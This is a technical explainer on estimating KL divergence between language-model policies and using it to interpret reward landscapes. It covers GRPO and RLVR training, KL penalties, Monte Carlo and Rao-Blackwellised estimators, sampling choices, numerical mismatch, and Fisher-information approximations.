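# KL divergence between language-model policies as a baseline for reading reward landscapes

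## Policies, rewards and KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions over the same set of outcomes differ. In work on large language models, the outcomes are pieces of text, and the divergence measures how much a change to a model, usually a round of training, has altered what the model writes. To understand training, some researchers nudge a trained model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) in various directions, score each resulting model on a set of problems, and plot the scores as a landscape. Some of them read the shape of the landscape as evidence of what training does to a model. But the nudged models also write different text from the original, some of them slightly different and some wildly so, and KL divergence measures that difference.

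### Language models as policies

A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and the software draws one. The probability of the whole completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give a completion probability of 0.36. Any particular long completion is very improbable. A thousand tokens at 0.9 each give a probability of about 2 in 10^46. It is therefore more useful to ask about groups of completions, such as all those that end in the right answer, than whether a model could have written one particular long solution.

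In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action. A language model is a policy whose actions are completions. Changing the model's weights generally changes the policy. A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at one moment of training. A rollout is one completion sampled from a policy and then given a score, called the reward.

For some tasks, a program can score a model's output. It compares the final number in a maths solution with the known answer, or runs generated code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on such scores. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it as the newest kind of post-training, the training done after a model has learned to predict text. A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which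 samples a group of completions for one prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable.

*DeepSeekMath* (Zhihong Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, sampling 64 completions per question and scoring them with a learned reward model. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking program. GRPO compares each completion with the rest of its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the completion's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In an example from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 become 1, −1, 1, −1. If only one completion in four succeeds, it gets about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. If all of them fail, every value is zero and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

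### The definition

Take one prompt and two policies, p and q. The KL divergence from p to q is the average, over completions y drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

The sum runs over every possible completion. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose there are only two outcomes, a correct answer and an incorrect one, and that p gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.5) while q gives them (0.6, 0.4). Then

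KL(p || q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.0912 + 0.1116 = 0.0204 nats

A single term can be negative, as the first one is here, but the total never is, and it equals zero only when the two policies give every completion the same probability. An observer who sees answers from p and has to work out whether they came from p or q gains 0.0204 nats of evidence per answer on average. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 3 nats, so the observer needs roughly 150 answers, whereas one answer would typically be enough if the divergence were 3 nats.

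The order of the two policies matters. Swapping them in the example gives 0.0201 nats, which is nearly the same because the policies are close. With q at (0.99, 0.01), however, KL(p || q) is 1.61 nats and KL(q || p) is 0.64. The average is over completions from the policy written first. Half of p's answers are incorrect, and q gives incorrect answers a probability of only 0.01, which raises the average. Answers drawn from q are almost never incorrect, so the disagreement about incorrect answers has little effect on the average. If q gives zero probability to a completion that p can produce, KL(p || q) is infinite. People often call the quantity "KL distance", including Lambert, who points out that it lacks the formal properties of a distance.

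In practice, one of the two policies is a fixed reference, either the model before training or the checkpoint under study. Forward KL is KL(reference || changed policy), with completions sampled from the reference. It grows large when the changed policy almost never produces completions that the reference often produces. Reverse KL is KL(changed policy || reference), with completions sampled from the changed policy. It grows large when the changed policy often produces completions that are improbable under the reference. Lambert calls the usual training penalty, KL(trained || reference), reverse KL, but Mao and colleagues call it forward KL, so checking the formula is safer than relying on the name.

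The sum over all possible completions of a real prompt is too large to compute, so researchers estimate it from samples and average the estimates over many prompts.

### Why training pipelines watch it

Optimising hard for a reward can wreck a model. Lambert describes runs that went off the rails and produced repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, or maths that reads well and ends in an absurd answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback the reward comes from a second model that predicts human preferences. That model has errors, and a policy under enough pressure will drift towards text that it overrates. The usual remedy charges the policy for leaving the reference:

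objective = average reward − β × KL(policy || reference)

The coefficient β sets how much reward a policy must gain for each nat of divergence from the reference policy to offset the KL penalty. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04 and put the KL term directly in GRPO's loss, whereas the older algorithm PPO subtracted it from the reward at each token.

When a checking program supplies the reward, there is no reward model to exploit, although the program can have gaps of its own. Many GRPO users have dropped the KL penalty. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a public training library, lists a default β of zero and describes omitting the KL term as common practice. *iGRPO* (2026), which develops a variant of GRPO, compared several small coefficients with zero, found that they brought only marginal gains and settled on zero. However, the documentation of another library, verl's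 *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, includes an instruction to turn on the KL term, with a default coefficient of 0.001.

The KL penalty seems to have helped in at least one case. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained models to write database queries. In a run without the penalty, the policy's outputs narrowed early and its accuracy leveled off. A second run used a coefficient of 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and then none, and it kept improving well past that point. The penalty kept the samples varied for longer, although keeping a policy close to the reference might be expected to limit exploration. This result comes from one model on one kind of task, so it does not show that the default coefficient of zero is wrong in general.

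Drift from the original model can still be measured when β is zero and training does not penalise it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions and tool use with GRPO, a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They then measured the forward KL from the original model on the new task's prompts. This KL predicted how much performance the model had lost on unrelated benchmarks, and the same relation held for models trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). A quadratic curve in KL accounted for 71% of the variance in this forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. The models trained by reinforcement learning had also moved less, in KL, than fine-tuned models that did equally well on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning's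 use of the model's own samples, which means that it shifts probability among completions the model already produces.

Hugging Face's trainer logs KL divergence only when the penalty coefficient β is nonzero. β is zero by default, so a run on the default settings does not record how far the policy moved, and a researcher who wants the divergence must compute it afterwards from saved checkpoints.

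### New behaviour or reweighted behaviour

RLVR might lead a model to solutions that the starting policy would rarely or never produce, which is called exploration. It might instead raise the probability of good solutions that the starting policy already produces fairly often, which is called sharpening.

Sharpening has a clean limiting case. Take the starting policy's correct completions, keep their relative probabilities, and throw everything else away. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the result the filtered model and identifies it as the fully correct policy closest to the starting one in KL. The best policy under a KL penalty approaches it as β shrinks towards zero. Its reverse KL from the start is easy to work out. If the starting policy answers a prompt correctly with probability s, filtering multiplies the probability of every correct completion by 1/s, so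 the divergence is ln(1/s). For a prompt that the model solves one time in five, that is 1.61 nats. A policy can thus go from 20% to 100% on a prompt, at modest KL, without writing a single completion that was not there before. (The forward KL is infinite, because the filtered model never makes the mistakes that the reference makes.)

For a prompt that the model solves one time in a thousand, filtering for correct answers gives a policy with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the original. A group of 64 samples will contain no correct answer about 94% of the time, and GRPO then has nothing to reinforce. Sharpening and exploration differ in degree, and the boundary between them depends on how many samples the training run can draw.

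*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether RLVR can teach a model new abilities. Those who think that it only draws out existing ability point out that a solution the model never samples earns no reward. The paper argues instead that training on sub-tasks within the model's reach can build chains of reasoning that were absent from the starting model. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because although a training run can only reward what the current policy writes, updates change that policy, and after many of them it may write things that the starting policy practically never would.

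The experimental evidence so far is mixed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with its GRPO-trained version on 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Training had raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated solutions with the base model, substituting the trained model's most likely token only where the two models' most likely tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" alone recovered 35%.

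The gain depends on particular choices at particular points. Zhang and colleagues also tried making the base model more confident everywhere, by sampling from its distribution over completions raised to the fourth power, but on AIME this did no better overall than always taking the most likely token. The 4% figure doesn't mean that training changed only 4% of the behaviour, since a token borrowed early affects everything the base model writes after it.

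Mao and colleagues trained checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, with coin flips in place of scores, so the rewards carried no information. In one set of 32 runs, the prompts contained a maths instruction followed by random tokens, with no problem to solve. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best run. The best of 32 runs doesn't show the typical result, but that run cannot have learned from its rewards which answers were right, and latent ability is the obvious explanation. The researchers also found two checkpoints with the same accuracy on synthetic arithmetic, 3.5%, whose best runs with genuine rewards ended at 8.5% and 55%. A checkpoint's accuracy before training can therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy afterwards.

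*Magistral* (2025), a report on the reasoning model of the same name, maps the reward around the model's final checkpoint. The developers shifted the checkpoint's weights by varying amounts along two directions taken from the training run, sampled 16 completions for each of 512 prompts at every point, and plotted the average reward. Such a map might show whether better behaviour lies close by, and whether training is searching for it or has settled into what the model already does.

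A nearby model differs from the checkpoint both in the reward it earns and in how far its outputs have moved. Magistral reports measurements that suggest this, since its shifted models wrote answers of different average lengths and reward rose with the logarithm of length. Suppose a checkpoint scores 0.60, and two models whose weights differ from it by the same amount score 0.58 and 0.30. A plot of reward against weights looks flat in the first direction and shows a steep drop in the second. But if the first model lies 0.01 nats from the checkpoint and the second lies 2 nats away, the drop may not reflect anything special about its direction. The second model's outputs have moved 200 times as far in KL, which the plot doesn't show.

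## Estimating KL divergence over sampled prompts

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^50 possible completions that are exactly ten tokens long, and KL divergence is a sum over all of those and over the completions of every other length. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that the sum has infinitely many terms. Efficient exact methods exist for a few very simple kinds of language model, but Amini and colleagues expect none for neural networks. To estimate KL(p || q) from samples instead:

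1. Choose a set of prompts and keep it fixed.
2. For each prompt, sample several completions from p, the policy written first.
3. Compute the log-probability of each completion under p and under q, and subtract the second from the first.
4. Average the differences over each prompt's completions, then average over the prompts.

Suppose we sample two completions from p for a prompt. The first has a log-probability of −412.0 under p and −413.5 under q, a difference of 1.5. The second has −398.2 under p and −397.9 under q, a difference of −0.3. The KL estimate for this prompt is the mean of the two differences, 0.6 nats.

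This Monte Carlo estimate is unbiased, meaning that estimates from many repeated samplings would average out to the true KL on those prompts. A single estimate can be far off, and can even be negative, although the true KL never is.

### Completions and tokens

Since a completion's probability is a product over its tokens, its log-ratio is a sum over them:

ln( p(y) / q(y) ) = Σ_t ln( p(y_t | y_<t) / q(y_t | y_<t) )

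Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the prefix, meaning the prompt and everything written before that token. Now hold one prefix fixed and average its term over the tokens that p might write next. By definition, the result is the KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions at that prefix. Averaging over the prefixes that p produces gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

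KL(p || q) = E_{y~p} [ Σ_t KL( p(· | y_<t) || q(· | y_<t) ) ]

The symbol E_{y~p} means the average over completions drawn from p. The sum includes the token that ends a completion, so two models that differ only in when they stop writing still have nonzero KL divergence.

For example, suppose that responses are two tokens long and that the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions for the first token is 0.02 nats. The divergence for the second token is 0.01 nats after the first token that p samples 90% of the time, and 1 nat after the one it samples 10% of the time. The total is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.129 nats, and most of it comes from a prefix that p seldom samples. Real models may be similar, since the base and GRPO-trained models that Zhang and colleagues compared usually had the same most likely token.

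KL divergence can be reported per completion or per token, and the two figures can rank models differently. Suppose model A writes 100-token answers that diverge from a checkpoint by 0.01 nats per token, and model B writes 1,000-token answers that diverge by 0.002 nats per token. A has moved five times as far as B per token, but only half as far per completion (1 nat versus 2). Because a checking program rewards the completion as a whole, the per-completion figure is the natural one to compare with the reward.

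Per-token KL can also be averaged in more than one way. Suppose a 100-token completion has a log-ratio of 1 nat and a 900-token completion has a log-ratio of 1.8 nats. Dividing each log-ratio by its own length and then averaging gives 0.006 nats per token, whereas dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens gives 0.0028. Two papers could therefore report these different figures for the same two models.

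### Three ways to use a log-ratio

The procedure above averages the log-ratio itself. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared it with two alternatives and called the three k1, k2 and k3. For a completion y sampled from p, let r = q(y)/p(y). (Schulman samples from q, so the letters p and q are the other way round there.) Then

k1 = −ln r

k2 = (ln r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

k1 is the log-ratio, and its positive and negative values mostly cancel when the policies are close. k2 squares the logarithm, so every sample adds something to the estimate whichever policy prefers it. k3 is k1 plus the quantity r − 1. The average of r under p is Σ p(y) × q(y)/p(y) = Σ q(y) = 1, provided that p can produce everything q can, so r − 1 averages zero and k3 has the same expected value as k1. Since ln r is never larger than r − 1, k3 is never negative.

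In the earlier example p gave a correct and an incorrect answer probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), q gave them (0.6, 0.4), and the true KL(p || q) was 0.0204 nats:

| Answer sampled from p | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.2 | −0.182 | 0.0166 | 0.0177 |
| Incorrect | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.0249 | 0.0231 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.0204 | 0.0208 | 0.0204 |

A single k1 sample is too high or too low by about ten times the true KL, while a single k3 sample is within 14% of it whichever answer is sampled. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the KL takes about 9,900 samples with k1 and two with k3. k2 varies almost as little as k3, but its expected value is slightly too high.

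Schulman found the same pattern with pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate was 20 times the KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. When the true KL was 0.5, the standard deviations for k1, k2 and k3 were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the KL, and k2 was 25% too high on average. k3 therefore looked like the best of the three, since it was unbiased and neither of the others varied less.

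*Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains why k1 does so badly for close policies. When two policies are close, the KL in either direction is approximately half the variance of the log-ratio. The standard deviation of k1 is therefore about √(2 × KL), which shrinks more slowly than the KL. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the KL takes roughly 200/KL completions, which is 400 when the KL is 0.5 nats and 20,000 when it is 0.01. In a reward landscape, the models closest to the checkpoint have the smallest KL, so k1's relative error is largest in the middle of the map.

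### Where k3 breaks down

Now let p give the two outcomes probabilities (0.999, 0.001) and let q give them (0.5, 0.5). The true KL(p || q) is 0.685 nats. On the common outcome, r is about 0.5 and k3 is 0.193. On the rare outcome, r is 500 and k3 is 493. Weighted by p, these k3 values average to 0.685, but 100 samples from p have a 90% chance of containing no rare outcome, in which case the estimate is 0.193. The estimate is 5.1 if the rare outcome appears once and higher if it appears more often, so no set of 100 samples gives an estimate near 0.685.

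k1 is much better here. It equals 0.692 on the common outcome, so a sample without the rare outcome gives an estimate only 1% too high. The term r − 1, which cancels the noise in k1 when the policies are close, can only do its work if the sample contains the rare cases where r is huge.

Such probabilities can arise in ordinary training. If the reference makes a mistake half the time and the policy has learned to avoid it, the policy resembles p in this example and the reference resembles q. Anyone who measures reverse KL after successful training may run into the problem.

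The size of k3 depends on whether r is a ratio for the whole completion or for one token. Suppose q gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than p does. The ratio for the whole completion is 1.05^200, or about 17,000, and k3 is about the same. Computing k3 at each token and adding the results gives 0.24. This sum is also unbiased, because r − 1 averages zero at every prefix. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the common way of estimating KL in reinforcement learning. The sum can still fail when p almost never writes a token that q often writes, but it avoids multiplying hundreds of ratios together.

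### Averaging over the whole vocabulary

Each estimator so far uses only the probability of the token that p happened to write. But a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every step, so the exact KL between the two next-token distributions is available at each prefix. Amini and colleagues add up these exact values along each sampled completion:

estimate = average over sampled completions of Σ_t KL( p(· | y_<t) || q(· | y_<t) )

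This estimate is unbiased by the chain rule, and it can't be negative because none of its terms can. The technique is called Rao-Blackwellisation, which means replacing a random quantity with its average given what is already known, in this case the prefix. For one-token answers the estimate is exact, so a single sample would give 0.0204 and 0.685 nats in the two examples above. For longer answers, it still varies with the prefixes sampled from p.

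The extra arithmetic is small compared with the computation needed to run the models. The main inconvenience is needing both models' probabilities at the same time. Storing one model's probabilities for a million tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, at two bytes each, would take 200 gigabytes. It is easier to compute the KL while the models run and keep only the result. The method cannot be used with a commercial model whose interface returns text without probabilities.

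Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their reference policy was a GPT-2 model that could already write film reviews. They trained it to write positive ones, using pairs of better and worse completions. To estimate KL(trained || reference), they sampled 4,000 completions from the trained model for each of 512 prompts. Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of a review.

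Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, later trained their own version of the model and repeated the test. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations with one completion per prompt, in nats:

| Estimator | Amini and colleagues | Re and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k1 (plain Monte Carlo) | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.69 ± 3.32 |
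| k3 on whole completions | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.47 ± 35.67 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.69 ± 2.05 |

The spreads in the two columns differ by factors of 14 to 21. Amini and colleagues seem to give the spread of an average over all 512 prompts, which should be smaller by a factor of about 23 (the square root of 512), while Re and colleagues give the spread for one prompt. The estimators rank in the same order in both columns. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator has the smallest spread, and the spread of k3 is more than ten times that of k1.

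k3 also came out too low in both tests. It differs from k1 only by r − 1, so for k3 to fall 0.48 nats short in the original test, r must have averaged 0.52 instead of 1 over some two million completions. Amini and colleagues attribute the shortfall to numerical instability. A shortage of the rare completions with enormous ratios would have the same effect, and they identify those completions as negative reviews, which the reference often wrote and the trained model hardly ever did. k2 would have been worse still. With a mean log-ratio of 6.69 and a standard deviation of 3.32, half the average square is about 28 nats.

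Amini and colleagues also offered a proof that their Rao-Blackwellised estimator never has a higher variance than k1, but Re and colleagues disproved the claim with a counterexample that uses two-letter strings. Policy p writes "ax" or "bx" with probability 1/2 each, while q writes each of these with probability 1/4 and "bz" with probability 1/2. The log-ratio is ln 2, or 0.693, for both strings p can write, so k1 is always exact. The Rao-Blackwellised estimate is 0.144 if p writes "ax" and 1.242 if p writes "bx", which is correct only on average. For "bx", k1 benefits because q is more likely than p to write "b" but less likely to follow it with "x", and these differences partly cancel in the log-ratio.

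Such cases are uncommon. Re and colleagues found that k1 had the lower variance in 1.5% of 4,096 combinations of prompts and model pairs, although the share was 12.3% for one pair. Rao-Blackwellisation reduced variance most for close policies. The reduction was only 14% for the GPT-2 pair with completions of up to 256 tokens, but between successive training stages of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it was equivalent to drawing 9 to 17 times as many samples. Rao-Blackwellisation is therefore particularly useful near the centre of a landscape, where k1 performs poorly. Whole-completion k3 may also work well there, but it becomes unreliable further out, and a landscape includes points in both regions.

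Plotting a reward landscape requires only the value of a KL estimate, but a KL penalty also needs a correct gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. A good estimate of KL can still give a bad gradient. If a KL estimator is part of the training loss, the software differentiates its formula with the samples held fixed, and so ignores that new weights would produce different samples. Shah and colleagues show that k1's gradient is then zero on average, so the penalty has no systematic effect. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), k3 gives the gradient of KL(reference || policy) instead of the intended KL(policy || reference). k2 has a biased value but the correct gradient, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines with the value of k3. When Shah and colleagues instead subtracted the estimates from the reward, k1 gave the correct gradient and stable training,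 while k3 led to collapse. A biased gradient doesn't always destabilize training, though, since k3 trained stably when it was in the loss.

### Few prompts or few completions

A KL estimate can be off because it uses too few completions per prompt or because it uses too few prompts. Let B be the standard deviation of the true KL from prompt to prompt, and W the standard deviation of the log-ratio among completions for one prompt. With N randomly chosen prompts and M completions for each,

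variance of the estimate = B²/N + W²/(N × M)

More completions reduce only the second term. Take W = 3.3 nats, about what Re and colleagues found for k1 with GPT-2, and suppose that B is 3 nats. A budget of 5,120 completions then gives these standard errors:

| Prompts | Completions per prompt | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 80 | 0.38 |
| 512 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 5,120 | 1 | 0.06 |

With 512 prompts, the error stays above 0.13 nats however many completions one samples. Treating the 5,120 completions in the middle row as independent would give an error of 0.06, less than half the true figure. Calculating one average per prompt, and then the standard error from the spread of those averages, avoids this underestimate. With at least two completions per prompt, one can also estimate B and W separately.

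The prompt error matters when the prompts represent a larger population, such as competition maths problems in general. If the claim is only about the 512 prompts in the test, B drops out and the completions are the only source of error. The spreads in the GPT-2 table reflect only this completion error, since the researchers resampled completions and kept the prompts the same. They don't measure how the KL would change with another 512 reviews.

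An average can also hide very uneven movement. If a perturbed model lies 0.01 nats from the checkpoint on 500 prompts and 5 nats away on the other 12, its mean KL is 0.13 nats, and the 12 prompts account for 92% of it. Another model might have the same mean because it moved by 0.13 nats on every prompt, so it helps to look at the figures for individual prompts before calling the two models equally distant.

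### Choices that change the number

Even with unlimited samples, the KL divergence between two sets of weights depends on the prompts. A change to the weights may greatly alter a model's answers to algebra problems while barely affecting the recipes it writes. For a reward landscape, KL should be estimated on the same prompts used to measure the rewards, with the same formatting. Re and colleagues, who tested chat models as well as GPT-2, made sure that both models in each pair received identical tokens.

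Direction also matters and is easy to get wrong in code. PyTorch's documentation for *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a function that computes k3 at each token, explains that the order of the two inputs determines the direction of the KL. The estimate is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the policy that the function treats as the sampler. Given other text, such as human-written solutions, the function still returns plausible non-negative numbers, but they estimate neither forward nor reverse KL.

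Temperature sharpens or flattens a model's distribution over tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If p gives two tokens probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and q gives them (0.5, 0.5) at a temperature of 1, KL(p || q) is 0.020 nats. At 0.5, p becomes (0.69, 0.31) while q stays the same, and the KL rises to 0.076. If someone samples from p at 0.5 but computes k1 from the probabilities at 1, k1 averages 0.058, which doesn't match the KL at either temperature.

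Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to reach a total probability such as 0.95. If p can then produce a token that q has discarded, KL(p || q) is infinite. In the extreme case of always choosing the most likely token, each policy has only one possible completion per prompt, so the KL is zero if the two completions match and infinite if they differ. Re and colleagues avoided these problems by sampling at a temperature of 1 without discarding any tokens. The rollouts used to measure reward need the same settings, or the plot will pair the reward of one policy with the KL of another.

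Limiting the length of completions can only lower the KL, because no term in the chain rule is negative. Re and colleagues stopped their completions at 50 or 256 tokens. If two models diverge by a constant 0.002 nats per token, a 256-token limit gives a KL of about 0.5 nats, whereas 4,000 tokens of reasoning would give 8 nats. Discarding unfinished completions is worse than cutting them short, because the remaining completions are no longer a fair sample from p.

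A model can appear to diverge from itself because researchers usually generate text with a fast inference program and compute probabilities for training with a separate one. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, because they differ in numerical precision, the order in which they add numbers, and their low-level arithmetic code. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average difference in a batch was small but that the largest could reach 1.0, which means that one program gave a token a probability of almost 1 and the other almost 0.

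These differences build up over a long answer. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) compared two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. BF16 keeps fewer significant digits, and with it the gap between the two programs' log-probabilities grew with the length of the response. With FP16, the gap was about 24 times smaller. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removed the gap by making both programs do identical arithmetic. This reduced the KL between them to exactly zero, whereas it had stayed above zero throughout an ordinary BF16 training run.

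A small numerical gap makes little difference for a perturbed model 2 nats from its checkpoint, but it could account for much of the reading for one 0.01 nats away. The obvious precaution is to score every completion under both policies with the same software at the same precision, ignoring the probabilities that the inference program reports. This does not quite solve the problem, because the completions still come from the inference program's slightly different version of p. A useful check is to run the checkpoint through the whole procedure as if it were a perturbed model, with the inference program's probabilities as p. Its true KL from itself is zero, so the result shows how large the numerical gap is.

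*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists some further sources of error. Software may convert a completion to text and then back into different tokens, so it is safer to pass the original tokens along. Some programs also report probabilities from before or after an adjustment such as top-p, and these don't match the distribution that produced the token.

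To judge how much divergence matters, one study trained several models independently with the same settings, measured the KL between them, and expressed other divergences as multiples of that figure. A model trained on text from an out-of-date copy of itself, with no correction, ended up 345 times as far from a normally trained model as two normally trained models were from each other. The choice of prefixes also mattered. Some training runs collapsed without the KL showing it, because the study had measured KL on prefixes written by the out-of-date copy. Forward KL from a checkpoint may have a similar weakness, since it is measured only on text the checkpoint wrote and so doesn't show what a damaged model does after generating its first strange token.

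### One set of completions for many models

A landscape may contain hundreds of perturbed models. For forward KL, KL(checkpoint || perturbed model), the completions all come from the checkpoint, so a researcher can generate them once and score them under every perturbed model. Scoring is much faster than generating, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing completion at once but must generate a new one token by token. With 512 prompts, 16 completions per prompt and 300 perturbed models, the researcher generates 8,192 completions, compared with about 2.5 million if each model needed a separate set.

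Reusing the checkpoint's completions also keeps their lengths the same for every model. The per-completion KL and the KL per token of the whole set then differ by a constant factor, so they rank the models the same way.

Estimating reverse KL, KL(perturbed model || checkpoint), requires completions sampled from each perturbed model. A landscape study already samples these to measure rewards. If it saved them, the only extra work is to compute their log-probabilities under both policies.

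Reverse KL can also be estimated from the checkpoint's completions by weighting each one by the ratio of its probability under the perturbed model to its probability under the checkpoint. Amini and colleagues give the formula. The estimate works for close policies but quickly gets worse as they move apart. If the log-ratio is normally distributed, the effective share of the sample is e^(−2 × KL), which is 82% at 0.1 nats but under 2% at 2 nats, where a thousand completions would count as about 18. Weighting each token only by its own ratio makes the weights less extreme, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that this corrects the choice of the next token and not the distribution of prefixes.

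Sharing one set of completions makes the errors in the map correlated. If the checkpoint wrote a few odd answers, they affect the estimate for every perturbed model, and adding more models does not average the effect away. The correlation can help when comparing two models, if the odd answers shift both estimates in the same direction. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 nats and the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.045 nats, compared with 0.14 if the errors were independent.

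For models on opposite sides of the checkpoint, though, k1 tends to err in opposite directions. If one change to the weights raises the earlier checkpoint's accuracy from 50% to 60% and the opposite change lowers it to 40%, both changed models are 0.0204 nats from the checkpoint. But if 53 of 100 answers sampled from the checkpoint are correct, which is within normal sampling variation, k1 estimates 0.008 nats for the 60% model and 0.033 for the 40% model, making the second appear four times as far away as the first. On the same 100 answers, k3 gives 0.0202 and 0.0206, and the Rao-Blackwellised estimator gives the exact value for both.

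## Distance in weights and distance in behaviour

The axes of a reward landscape show distance in weights, usually the Euclidean norm of the difference between two models' parameters. This distance is quick to compute and needs no prompts or sampling. It tracks KL divergence for small steps along a single direction, but steps of the same length in different directions can produce KL divergences that differ by a factor of thousands.

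### The divergence caused by a small step

Let θ be the weights of a checkpoint and d a small change to them. The forward KL, KL(checkpoint || changed model), is the average of ln p_θ(y) − ln p_{θ+d}(y) over completions y sampled from the checkpoint. Expanding the second logarithm around θ gives

ln p_{θ+d}(y) ≈ ln p_θ(y) + g(y)·d + ½ d′H(y)d

Here g(y) is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights, H(y) is the matrix of its second derivatives, and d′H(y)d is the sum of d_i H_ij d_j over all pairs of weights i and j.

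Averaging over y removes the gradient term. Probabilities always sum to one, so any gains and losses in probability cancel, and Σ p_θ(y) g(y) = Σ ∇p_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0. Differentiating this equation once more shows that H(y) averages to −F, where F is the average of g(y)g(y)′. F is the Fisher information matrix, and the result is

KL ≈ ½ d′Fd

Reverse KL has the same approximation. The quantity d′Fd is the average of (g(y)·d)², the squared change in log-probability, so the KL between two close policies is about half the variance of their log-ratio.

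For a model whose single weight is the log-odds of answering correctly, F is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. Raising the log-odds by 0.405 takes p from 0.5 to 0.6. The formula gives ½ × 0.25 × 0.405² = 0.0205 nats, and the true forward KL is 0.0204 nats.

For larger steps, the approximation can overestimate or underestimate the KL divergence. Raising the log-odds by 4.6 takes p from 0.5 to 0.99, for which the formula gives 2.64 nats and the true figure is 1.61. If the checkpoint starts at p = 0.999 and the change brings it down to 0.5, the formula gives 0.024 nats and the true figure is 0.685, nearly 30 times as much. F is tiny at a confident checkpoint because a small change barely affects an answer that is almost certain, but it doesn't measure what happens once that confidence is gone. Another problem in real networks is that F itself changes along the way, because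 the log-probabilities are complicated functions of the weights.

For a model with 4 billion weights, F has 1.6 × 10^19 entries, which is too many to store. It is mainly useful for understanding why equal distances in weights can give very different KLs. Suppose a model has two weights and F = diag(100, 0.01), meaning 100 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of length 0.1 along the first axis gives a KL of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats. The same step along the second axis gives 0.00005 nats. A landscape plot would show the two changed models at the same distance from the centre, although the first model's KL from the original is 10,000 times as large as the second's.

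*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation to bound how far one training update can move the weights. If the update's KL is at most K, and d′Fd is at least μ times the squared length of d in every direction the update can take, then the weight distance is at most about √(2K/μ). With the two-weight F, μ is 0.01, so a KL of 0.5 nats allows a distance of up to about 10. The bound requires μ to be above zero. If some available direction leaves the outputs unchanged, the weights can move any distance along it with zero KL.

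### Random noise

Now replace the chosen step with Gaussian noise that has standard deviation s on every weight, independently. On average, the product d_i d_j is s² when i and j are the same weight and zero otherwise. Only the diagonal entries of F survive in the average of ½ d′Fd:

expected KL = ½ s² tr F

The trace, tr F, is the sum of the diagonal entries. With F = diag(100, 0.01) and s = 0.1, the expected KL is 0.50005 nats, nearly all of it from the first weight.

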